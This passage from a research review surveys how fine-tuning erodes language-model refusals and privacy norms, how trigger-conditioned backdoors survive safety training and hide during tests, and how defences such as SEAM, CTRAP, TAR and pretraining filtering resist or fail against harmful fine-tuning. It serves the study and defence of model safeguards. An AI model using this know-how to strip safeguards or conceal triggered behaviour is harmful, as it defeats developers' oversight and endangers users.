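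The ranking is also relative, so even the 100 examples with the least conflict may still have some. A better test would measure how much each update, including the part due to the optimiser's momentum, changes the probability of a refusal. Ruscio and colleagues used this approach for sentiment and news classification.

### Is the recognition of harm still there?

Other work supports the idea that recognising harm and acting on it are separate. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a response. A linear probe on the activations there can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and more clearly so further into the response. The activations at the generated words give a much weaker signal. A model can therefore represent a response as harmful while it continues to write it.

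In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers supplied a harmful opening for the answer, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so removing the weights had not erased the underlying knowledge.

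Orgad and colleagues found these weights easier to separate from general ability in safety-trained models than in base models. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the separation grew gradually during post-training, especially after training on preferences between answers. Safety training therefore seems to change more than the first few tokens, even if refusals depend heavily on those tokens.

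Guo and colleagues looked for the surviving signal in a Llama model after fine-tuning on 100 examples. They applied the model's own readout to each layer's activations to get scores for refusal words and compliant words. On harmful requests, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant scores rose earlier and ended higher. This fits the routing account. However, they used the highest score in each set of words, which can rise in late layers for reasons unrelated to harm. Running the same measurement on harmless requests would show how much of the rise is specific to harmful ones.

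They also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. But only the readout follows that layer, so this copy nearly guarantees the original output and doesn't show where the change occurred. Copies at earlier layers are more informative because the fine-tuned model's remaining layers still process them. Those copies had smaller effects, which is consistent with a change in the late layers.

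Another argument for routing uses the Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity behind elastic weight consolidation. After fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals to one group of weights in the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues infer that refusals had become fragile there. But they calculated the Fisher information from the gradients of fixed refusal answers. These gradients tend to grow when a model stops giving those answers, so the increase may be partly a result of losing the refusals rather than the cause.

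### How easily refusals return

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 100 Alpaca examples, then brought harmful answers back to 0% in both models with ten safety examples. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, they needed 50. The routing account predicts this recovery. In the earlier experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca still left 22.1% of answers harmful. The models and settings differ, but one likely reason for the contrast is that Guo and colleagues gave the safety examples last.

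Fast recovery doesn't show how much the models had retained, because there was no control model that lacked safety training. A base model pretrained on text containing millions of polite refusals might also learn to refuse from ten examples. The benchmarks used after recovery were mostly multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which wouldn't show whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests.

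Guo and colleagues also started the model's answers with an apology, without changing its weights. This reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. They argue that the apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the relevant representations must have survived.

Earlier results from Qi, Panda and colleagues make this argument much weaker. They gave refusal openings to a base Llama-2 model, which had no safety training to preserve, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Continuing a refusal is a common pattern in ordinary text, so a model can learn it in pretraining. The apology test supports the claim that the opening largely determines the rest of an answer, but it can't show that a model's safety training is intact.

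### When the representations seem to change

Fine-tuning may do deeper damage to a second kind of safety behaviour, contextual privacy, which Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied in *Privacy Collapse*. Contextual privacy means sharing personal information only where it is appropriate. For example, an assistant may need a user's medical history to book an appointment, but it shouldn't mention that history in an email to a colleague.

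Researchers generated 3,000 conversations with an office assistant and gave each request two equally useful answers. In one set of answers, the assistant used emails, files and other personal information whenever they were relevant. In the other, it asked for permission first. Neither set contained an explicit privacy violation. The researchers trained separate copies of six models on each set and tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios.

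Training on the first set lowered accuracy by an average of 70.2% relative to the original score, while training on the second lowered it by less than 1.5%. Both sets used the same requests, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the larger drop. The models had probably learned a general habit of using whatever information was available.

Ordinary datasets had smaller but still substantial effects:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
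|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

*Relative change in accuracy on the privacy scenarios.*

Training on school mathematics had almost no effect. After training on emotional conversations or customer support, the models' scores on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense scores stayed level or improved. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss of privacy. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed activations furthest from the private answer reduced the privacy loss for GPT-4o-mini from 24.3% to 14.9%.

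Goel and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's activations before and after the office-assistant training. At each layer, they used 50 scenarios and subtracted the average activation for answers that leaked private information from the average for answers that protected it. The resulting direction changed sharply in the late layers, and in the last layer its cosine similarity with the original was −0.75. The equivalent direction for common-sense questions stayed almost the same.

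Goel and colleagues interpret this as damage to the model's privacy representations. The reversal is clear, but it doesn't necessarily mean that those representations were erased. Activations near the output largely reflect what the model is about to write, so we would expect a changed preference to change them too. If the private and leaky answers remain far apart in the opposite direction, a newly fitted probe could still separate them perfectly, as it could with cats and dogs after their activations had swapped places. Retraining the model on a few cautious examples, and comparing its recovery with that of a control model that had never learned privacy norms, would give better evidence of what survived.

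The contrast with refusals may be smaller than it looks, because Guo and colleagues measured whether scores for refusal words still rose, while Goel and colleagues measured whether a direction stayed the same. Each team could have reached a different conclusion with the other's method. The clearest difference is that the office-assistant training examples taught the models a competing rule about personal information.

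### Returning to the pretraining distribution

If safety training is only a small addition to pretraining, further training might tend to undo it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity and measures it through data compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter encodings. The theory predicts that further training will change the model's compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the corpus should change only about a thousandth as much.

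According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory implies that pretrained models should resist safety training, and that models with deeper safety training should return to their earlier behaviour faster because they have moved further from it. In the original experiments, training a model away from its aligned behaviour consistently gave a lower loss than training it towards that behaviour. Larger models lost their alignment faster at first and more slowly later. However, the theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment.

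Guo and colleagues' results give only mixed support to the prediction about deeper training. They fine-tuned both model families on two sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, which gives four comparisons. Models with 256 extra safety examples ended with more harmful answers than the released models in all four, as the theory would suggest, but those with 10,000 extra examples ended with fewer in three. The number of safety examples is an imperfect measure of how far a model has moved, so this isn't a decisive test.

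The bilingual experiment also shows that later training can suppress a behaviour even if the model learned it from a large pretraining corpus. The model largely stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only training, although its French was still easy to restore at that point. Elasticity may be a better description of how easily pretrained behaviour returns than of whether new data can suppress it.

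### Behaviours that survive safety training

Some behaviours learned after pretraining are much harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which tries to provoke bad behaviour and train it away. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the harmful behaviour remained.

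Ordinary gradient descent can explain much of this persistence. If the safety data rarely contains the trigger, the loss rarely penalises the behaviour that follows it. The updates therefore don't directly suppress that behaviour, though they may still disturb it, just as English-only training eventually disturbed French.

Other studies show that models can learn conditional behaviours. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when they included a trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. Goel and colleagues trained models to be careless with personal information only when a trigger was present, and the models otherwise kept their usual standard of privacy. Neither result replicates the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found, because testing for persistence requires another round of safety training after the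 model has learned the conditional behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that contributed to this spread. When they removed those weights before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights identified from one narrow area also reduced the spread from another.

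This suggests that a developer could limit the broader behaviour without preventing the narrow one, but it is evidence only about prevention. To test whether brief further training reverses emergent misalignment, a tester would need to fine-tune the model again and check that it stays aligned, because a behaviour that disappears from the output can return as quickly as refusals did.

### Amount, stage and overlap

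The number of training steps does not explain these differences well. Llama lost most of its refusals in 25 updates of full fine-tuning, while conditional behaviours survived several kinds of safety training. The stage of training does not explain them either, because models acquired both the refusals and the conditional behaviours after pretraining. Pretraining may still matter by making some behaviours easy to restore. For example, a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training only has to make it start one.

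Overlap between the old behaviour and the new data may better explain how well a behaviour holds up. Alpaca examples look like requests a chat model might refuse, but nearly all of them show the model complying, so they train the response openings that refusals depend on. Training on school mathematics, which looks much less like a conversation about a risky request, barely affected Llama-2's refusals or GPT-4o-mini's privacy. A trigger that never appears in the safety data has almost no overlap with it.

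But overlap in topic or format can't be the whole explanation. Hawkins and colleagues used the same 1,000 examples in every language, apart from translation errors, and still found large differences between languages. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. A larger movement didn't reliably mean a larger loss of refusals. In five of the six models, English data moved the direction furthest, yet often left compliance closest to its original level. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance, while Gemma-3 4B and Qwen3 4B showed the opposite pattern.

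The shallow account of lost refusals has been tested most directly, and constraining the first five tokens largely prevented the loss. The evidence for routing is suggestive but needs controls, and the experiment with low-conflict examples tested only one version of gradient interference. The office-assistant experiment is a good model for testing overlap because it kept the requests and the number of examples fixed and changed only whether the assistant asked before using personal information. A similar experiment on refusals could use a fixed set of borderline but harmless requests and vary only how cautiously the example answers begin.

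## Models trained to collapse when fine-tuned on chosen data

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and training on even harmless examples can remove its refusals. Some researchers have tried to use forgetting as a safeguard. They want a model that works normally as released and that users can fine-tune for permitted tasks, but that fails when someone fine-tunes it on forbidden data.

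Fine-tuning on the forbidden task can fail in two ways. If learning is blocked, the model hardly improves at that task but keeps its other abilities. In general collapse, it loses those abilities too and becomes useless. A tester needs to score both the forbidden task and the other abilities to tell these apart, because a model that writes random words gives as few harmful answers as one that refuses.

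Neither form makes the forbidden task impossible, since a determined person could train a new network from scratch. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, therefore define the goal by cost. For a task with n training examples, they compare

advantage = best score from fine-tuning the released model − best score from training a randomly initialised network,

with the same number of attempts at finding good settings for each. If the released model reaches 80% and the new network 65%, pretraining has saved the attacker 15 points' worth of data collection. The aim is an advantage of zero or less on the forbidden task and the usual large advantage on permitted ones.

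### Simulating the fine-tuning before release

Henderson and colleagues call their method meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). It repeats three steps:

1. In an inner loop, fine-tune a copy of the model on the forbidden task for K steps.
2. Measure the copy's loss on the forbidden task after each of those steps, and the original's loss on a permitted task.
3. In an outer loop, change the original weights θ to lower

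L_permitted(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_forbidden(θ_k),

where θ_k are the copy's weights after k steps. The minus sign means that the outer loop raises the forbidden loss. Because it calculates gradients back through the simulated fine-tuning, it looks for starting weights from which that fine-tuning goes badly. The simulated attacker improves too, since the method also trains its readout and its learning rate.

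When the forbidden task has only two possible answers, the model could raise its loss on that task by confidently swapping them, while still holding the information needed to answer correctly. MLAC prevents this by fitting a linear correction to the simulated attacker's outputs before measuring the loss.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short professional biographies, using BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The permitted task was to identify the person's occupation, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a new network learned the forbidden task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they searched 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings for the one that best recovered the forbidden task, and repeated the search six times.

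The treated model learned to identify gender about as well as a randomly initialised network, however many examples it was given. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to produce this result in test runs of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which trains the representations so that a classifier can't predict gender from them but doesn't simulate fine-tuning, gave no protection once fine-tuning began.

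The evidence on permitted fine-tuning is weaker. The treated model learned the occupation task from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on that task. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave other permitted tasks to later work. The experiment shows that learning can be blocked in a tiny model tested on one pair of tasks, but it doesn't show general collapse.

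### Setting two gradients against each other

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that aims to make a model collapse when it is fine-tuned on forbidden data. SEAM uses the gradient-interference rule from the theory section. It trains the model until the gradients on forbidden and general data point in opposing directions, so a small step that lowers the loss on one raises the loss on the other.

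A model with one weight w shows the effect. Let the general loss be w² and the forbidden loss (w − 3)², and release the model at w = 0.5. The slopes are 1 and −5, so they have opposite signs. Fine-tuning on forbidden data with a step size of 0.1 gives:

| Step | w | Forbidden loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.50 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.56 | 1.96 |
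| 3 | 1.72 | 1.64 | 2.96 |

The rule predicts that the first step raises the general loss by 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5. The actual rise is 0.75, and curvature accounts for the other 0.25. Fine-tuning on general data would move w towards 0, which would improve general performance and raise the forbidden loss.

If the model has a second weight and the forbidden loss depends only on that one, the two gradients are at right angles, and an attacker can train the model on the forbidden task without reducing its general ability. An ordinary language model seems closer to this case, because harmful fine-tuning usually leaves most of its general ability in place, so SEAM has to create the conflict between the gradients.

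It does so by minimising three terms together:

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_oppose.

- **L_oppose** is the cosine similarity between the gradient on forbidden data and the gradient on general data. It ranges from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they are exactly opposed.
- **L_unlearn** is minus the loss on forbidden answers, so lowering it makes those answers less likely. Fine-tuning then needs more steps to restore them, and each step does more damage. To limit harm to other abilities, the method uses the logarithm of the forbidden loss, so that a rise from 2 to 4 counts as much as one from 4 to 8.
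- **L_refuse** is the ordinary loss on refusals of the same harmful requests. It teaches the model what to say instead and keeps the unlearning from wrecking it.

Wang, Zhu and Wang used 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs as forbidden data and 4,000 Alpaca instructions as general data, with refusals written by GPT-4o. They set α to 1 and β to 0.01 and trained for 500 steps.

The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions. If the gradient on general data were a tenth as long, the cosine would be the same, but a step would do a tenth as much first-order damage. A low L_oppose therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will collapse, which has to be tested by fine-tuning it.

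### Avoiding second derivatives

Minimising L_oppose means finding how the angle between two gradients changes as the weights change. Gradients are already first derivatives, so this requires H, the table of second derivatives from the theory section. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

SEAM doesn't need the whole table. Write g_f and g_g for the forbidden and general gradients, ĝ_f and ĝ_g for the same gradients scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine. The derivative of c is

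H_f δ_f / ‖g_f‖ + H_g δ_g / ‖g_g‖, with δ_f = ĝ_g − c ĝ_f and δ_g = ĝ_f − c ĝ_g.

Each δ is the part of one gradient's direction that lies at right angles to the other, because only a sideways change can turn a gradient. The formula uses H only through its product with δ, and that product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along δ. It can be estimated from two gradients:

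H δ ≈ [g(θ + εδ) − g(θ)] / ε.

For instance, if one entry of the gradient is 4.000 at the current weights and 4.006 after a move with ε = 0.001, the corresponding entry of Hδ is about 6. Each training step therefore needs only two extra gradient calculations, one for each kind of data.

Wang, Zhu and Wang prove that the leading error term shrinks in proportion to ε. But when ε is tiny, the difference between the two gradients is lost to rounding error. In their tests, both 10⁻⁶ and values of 10⁻² or more either harmed the released model or weakened the collapse, so they used 10⁻³. Training still took about three times as long as without L_oppose.

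### Results on forbidden data

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 new harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. A classifier scored how harmful the model's answers were. General ability is the average score on four tests, where guessing would give roughly 25%.

| Learning rate | Original: harmfulness / ability | SEAM: harmfulness / ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.0 / 51.6 | 5.0 / 50.8 |
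| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 / 51.7 | 2.6 / 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 / 50.6 | 3.1 / 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 / 49.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 / 50.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

*Percentages, averaged over 20 runs after fine-tuning.*

SEAM blocked harmful learning at the lowest learning rate and caused collapse at the two highest. At the lowest rate, the model learned almost nothing harmful and stayed useful. When it collapsed, it wrote strings of disconnected short words. The original model kept its general ability at every rate, so aggressive training alone doesn't explain the collapse.

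The two failures also have different causes. When Wang, Zhu and Wang cut the weight of L_oppose to a hundredth of its usual value, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ raised harmfulness to 67.5% and left ability at 47.3%, so the model no longer collapsed. But at 5 × 10⁻⁵, harmfulness was still only 3.3%. L_oppose therefore causes the collapse, while the unlearning and refusal terms can block gentler fine-tuning largely without it.

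SEAM was less reliable on other models and data. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability exceeds 30%. By that standard, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights failed at one learning rate (17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ability), and so did one with 8 billion (12.6% and 35.5%). Llama-2 failed at the lowest rate when the attack used categories of harm that SEAM had not trained on (11.7% and 49.7%). These are narrow failures, since the original models' harmfulness was 77.4%, 78.0% and 27.1% in the same tests. At higher rates, Llama-2 also collapsed on the unfamiliar categories, so SEAM's effect was not limited to the categories it had trained on.

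### Results on permitted data

SEAM barely affected ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2. After training on sentiment, news topics or school mathematics, the protected model scored within 1.5 points of the original. It did slightly better on following instructions, at 43.7% compared with 40.4%. The scores were also close after training on exam questions in mathematics, medicine or law.

The loss of general ability before any fine-tuning varied more. SEAM lowered Llama-2's score by less than a point, but it lowered the score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 61.5% to 55.2%, which is about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. The loss would affect every user, including those who never fine-tune.

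Harmless data that resembles harmful data is a harder test of selectivity. Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned on 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive, paired with helpful answers. The protected model's ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But they used LoRA, which hardly triggers the collapse even on harmful examples, where ability fell only to 48.6% and 47.7% in two runs. Full fine-tuning on the same requests would be a much better test.

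Mixed data also did not trigger a collapse. When a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest came from Alpaca, harmfulness reached 76.6% for the original model and 9.5% for the protected one, whose ability stayed at 50.8%. Wang, Zhu and Wang describe a gradual loss of usefulness as the harmful share grows, but the scores hardly fall up to this share. This helps developers whose datasets accidentally contain some harmful text. It also means that the protection in this test came entirely from blocked learning.

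### Training for a particular collapse

*CTRAP* (2025) trains for collapse more directly. During training, it simulates one step on harmful data and optimises the model to produce a fixed, useless output at the resulting weights. The model should still work at its actual weights.

To first order, this is close to SEAM. If L_c is a loss that is low when the output has collapsed, its value after a simulated step of size s is about

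L_c(θ) − s (g_f · g_c).

To lower this value without collapsing the released model, training has to make g_f · g_c large, so that harmful fine-tuning also moves the model towards collapse. SEAM makes the harmful gradient oppose the gradient that improves general ability, and CTRAP aligns it with the gradient towards a chosen form of failure. CTRAP simulates only one fine-tuning step, whereas MLAC simulated up to 16, so CTRAP's effect later in a long run depends on the gradients staying roughly the same.

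In *CTRAP*'s tests, fine-tuning on purely harmful data lowered the harmful loss and sharply degraded general ability. Mixed data had both effects more slowly, and harmless data had neither.

### Blocking fine-tuning in general

MLAC, SEAM and CTRAP all need examples of what they are meant to prevent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, need no such examples because they make a model hard to fine-tune on any data without a secret key. The key is a mask, a list of which weights they trained. After about 500 steps of pretraining, they pick the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and freeze the other 30% at their random starting values for the rest of pretraining. They then release all the weights but not the mask.

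An authorised user gets the mask and trains only the weights that were trained in pretraining. A user without the mask also changes the weights that were frozen. Pretraining fitted the trained weights around the frozen ones, so moving the frozen ones should disturb the model. Wang, Li and colleagues support this with the second-order expansion from the theory section, assuming that the loss curves upwards along the frozen directions and is fairly flat along the trained ones.

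These are results for a model with about 1.1 billion weights after full fine-tuning without the mask:

| Task | Ordinary pretraining: before / after | Private mask: before / after | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 50.7 / 83.1 | 50.8 / 76.0 | 78% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 36.8 / 86.5 | 38.7 / 78.2 | 80% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 36.8 / 71.2 | 32.8 / 59.5 | 78% |
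| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.6 / 79.4 | 50.7 / 63.8 | 45% |

*Accuracy in percent. The last column compares the two models' gains.*

Unauthorised users lost some of the benefit of fine-tuning but kept most of it on three of these four tasks. Authorised fine-tuning usually worked better than unauthorised fine-tuning, and a randomly chosen mask of the same size gave weaker protection. Both comparisons suggest that the effect depends on which weights are chosen, not only on pretraining fewer of them.

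Wang, Li and colleagues also claim that the mask preserves the released model's abilities, but these scores can't show that, because both models were near chance on most of the tasks before fine-tuning and had little ability to preserve. The training settings imply that the models were pretrained on about 164 million tokens, or 0.15 per weight, compared with 20 per weight for the least-trained models that Marek and colleagues studied. A well-trained model might respond quite differently. Even if the method works at scale, it blocks both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, so it isn't an example of selective collapse.

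### What outside tests found

So far, only the designers of each method have tested it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared designers' claims of resistance to harmful fine-tuning with tests by others. Designers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result that outside testers had confirmed was resistance to several hundred steps.

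Part of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and training steps in the other. With four examples per step, as in SEAM's main test, 2,000 examples make only 500 steps. But Casper and colleagues also cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), among other work, as evidence that even methods designed to resist such training have failed under outside testing. When a method held up longer, the model usually lost a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

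TAR, a method with a contested record, simulates attacks during training much as MLAC does, but on large language models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as the first method to withstand the attacks its developers considered. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues later tested TAR and other defences with a common procedure in *TAMPERBENCH* (2026). They evaluated 21 models with nine kinds of modification and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and modification. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro.

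That last condition makes the benchmark suitable for self-destructing models, because an attack that collapses the model doesn't count as a success. It also matters for unprotected models. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition and looked only for the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro under full fine-tuning. A designer who reports a collapse therefore has to show that an unprotected model survives the same training, as Wang, Zhu and Wang did for SEAM.

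With the condition in place, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one modification. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected Llama 3 model's. But before any modification, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

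Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, using the settings from the original papers. One of them, SDD, is similar to SEAM and is meant to make a model's answers worse when someone trains it on harmful data. For two of the three models, the SDD version's average harmfulness after malicious modification was within 0.04 of the unprotected version's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two.

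Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, CTRAP or the private mask, so their results for SDD and TAR may not apply to those methods. The results are still a good reason to treat the designers' own figures as provisional.

### How much the designers have to foresee

Settings chosen for one attack may not help against another. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, TAR and Booster, against a short attack with mostly harmless data. The tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength harmful fine-tuning, no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82.

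SEAM works across a wider range of fine-tuning settings. It remained effective when Wang, Zhu and Wang changed the number of harmful examples, the optimiser and the length of training, and runs of 50,000 steps at low learning rates still ended in collapse. Using mathematics problems instead of Alpaca as the general data also made little difference, so the designers don't need to guess exactly which harmless data a user will care about.

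SEAM's theory covers less than these tests do. Opposed gradients guarantee damage only for a small step of plain gradient descent, whereas Adam makes the step about the same size for every weight. Suppose the forbidden gradient is (10, −1) and the general gradient is (−2, −5). Their dot product is −15, so a plain step of size η raises the general loss by about 15η. Adam's first step is about (−η, η), which *lowers* the general loss by about 3η. The main tests used a version of Adam and still produced a collapse, so the opposition in the trained models must usually be broad enough to survive the rescaling. This is an empirical finding about those runs, and the loss function doesn't guarantee it for every optimiser.

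SEAM also protects only against changes that resemble the fine-tuning it was built for. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that another way of modifying the weights succeeded 98% of the time on the protected Llama-2, compared with 99% on the original. Extra training on more varied refusals reduced the 98% to 36%.

Even a reliable collapse would only make an attack slower and more expensive. An attacker whose model collapses still has the released weights and can start again. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though suitable training data may be harder to get.

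The boundary of the forbidden data is equally uncertain. SEAM's collapse spread to categories of harm outside its training set, as its designers intended, but the method doesn't specify where that spread should stop. A company building a filter for abusive messages, for example, has to train on abusive messages and may want to use full fine-tuning. It isn't known whether that would trigger the collapse. The published tests show that the collapse isn't indiscriminate, but their permitted tasks were mostly far from anything harmful, so they don't show how close a task can come to harmful data without triggering it.

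### What a collapse shows about stored abilities

The collapse is weak evidence about where abilities are stored, including whether harmful and general abilities share the same weights. The original Llama-2 learned the harmful data and kept its general ability, so the two were separable before SEAM. SEAM then made them dependent in 500 steps while hardly changing the scores. The collapse shows how the loss changes around the released weights, which training can reshape.

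Wang, Zhu and Wang plotted gradients from harmful and harmless batches and found them more than 90 degrees apart. The plot used the second and third main directions of variation and left out the first because the two groups already differed along it in every model. The angle in that plane can differ greatly from the angle across all the weights, so the plot adds less evidence than it seems to.

It is also unclear what a collapsed model has lost. Wang, Zhu and Wang retrained one on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, and its score rose only from 24.5% to between 24.9% and 25.8%, depending on the data. They suggest that a full repair might take as many resources as training from scratch. But a randomly initialised network would probably also stay near chance after the same retraining, so the result doesn't show whether the collapsed model retained more than such a network. The researchers also tried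 only one learning rate. Restoring a few layers from the released model, as Ramasesh and colleagues did with image classifiers, would test whether the remaining layers still work. Deeb and Roger's method, retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others, would show whether particular knowledge had survived.

Slow relearning is normally some evidence that a network has lost an ability, especially if it relearns no faster than a new network. But MLAC trains models to relearn slowly, and a model could do this either by discarding the information or by keeping it at weights from which gradient descent makes poor progress. Relearning speed cannot distinguish these two cases in a model trained this way. The ambiguity is smaller for a model that never learned the material, which is the aim of filtering the pretraining data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

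## Pretraining experiments on capabilities that resist relearning

If post-training only suppresses a capability, fine-tuning can bring it back by undoing the suppression. A model that never acquired the capability has to learn it from the new data, which should take longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this prediction in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining language models with and without text related to biological weapons.

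### Filtering the pretraining data

The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms common in papers relevant to such weapons. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 42% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, so it also removed a lot of harmless biology. A weaker version used a classifier to let some harmless documents back in near the end of pretraining.

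Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach that total. The researchers tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Three other language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone, without seeing the question, so the researchers also scored these separately:

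| Pretraining data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the 868 harder questions, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, but they fell to about chance in a version of the test that scored each answer separately without showing the alternatives. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, and the unfiltered one scored 45.7%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised both models' WMDP-Bio scores by about two points, so the gap between them wasn't due to unfamiliarity with the format.

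### How long the difference lasted

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method changes the model's activations on dangerous text until they are at right angles to the original ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on two passes through 24,453 biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total.

The circuit-broken model returned to about the unfiltered model's score after a small part of this training. The filtered models improved too, but they still scored below the unfiltered model when the runs ended, so it is unknown how long the gap would have lasted. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering's advantage over post-training methods was more than a factor of ten.

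Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly restored the circuit-broken model's score but had no effect on the filtered models. The articles contain little or nothing that answers the test questions, so the circuit-broken model must have retained most of the answers.

However, when the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering out toxic text has also not reliably protected models from fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

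The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors, but the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The *Deep Ignorance* team claims only that filtering resists fine-tuning and does not expect it to withstand unlimited high-quality data. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call curating and filtering training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

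### The same function at a different speed

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) object that relearning speed also depends on how a model's weights are parameterized. Two models can give the same output for every input and still learn at very different speeds.

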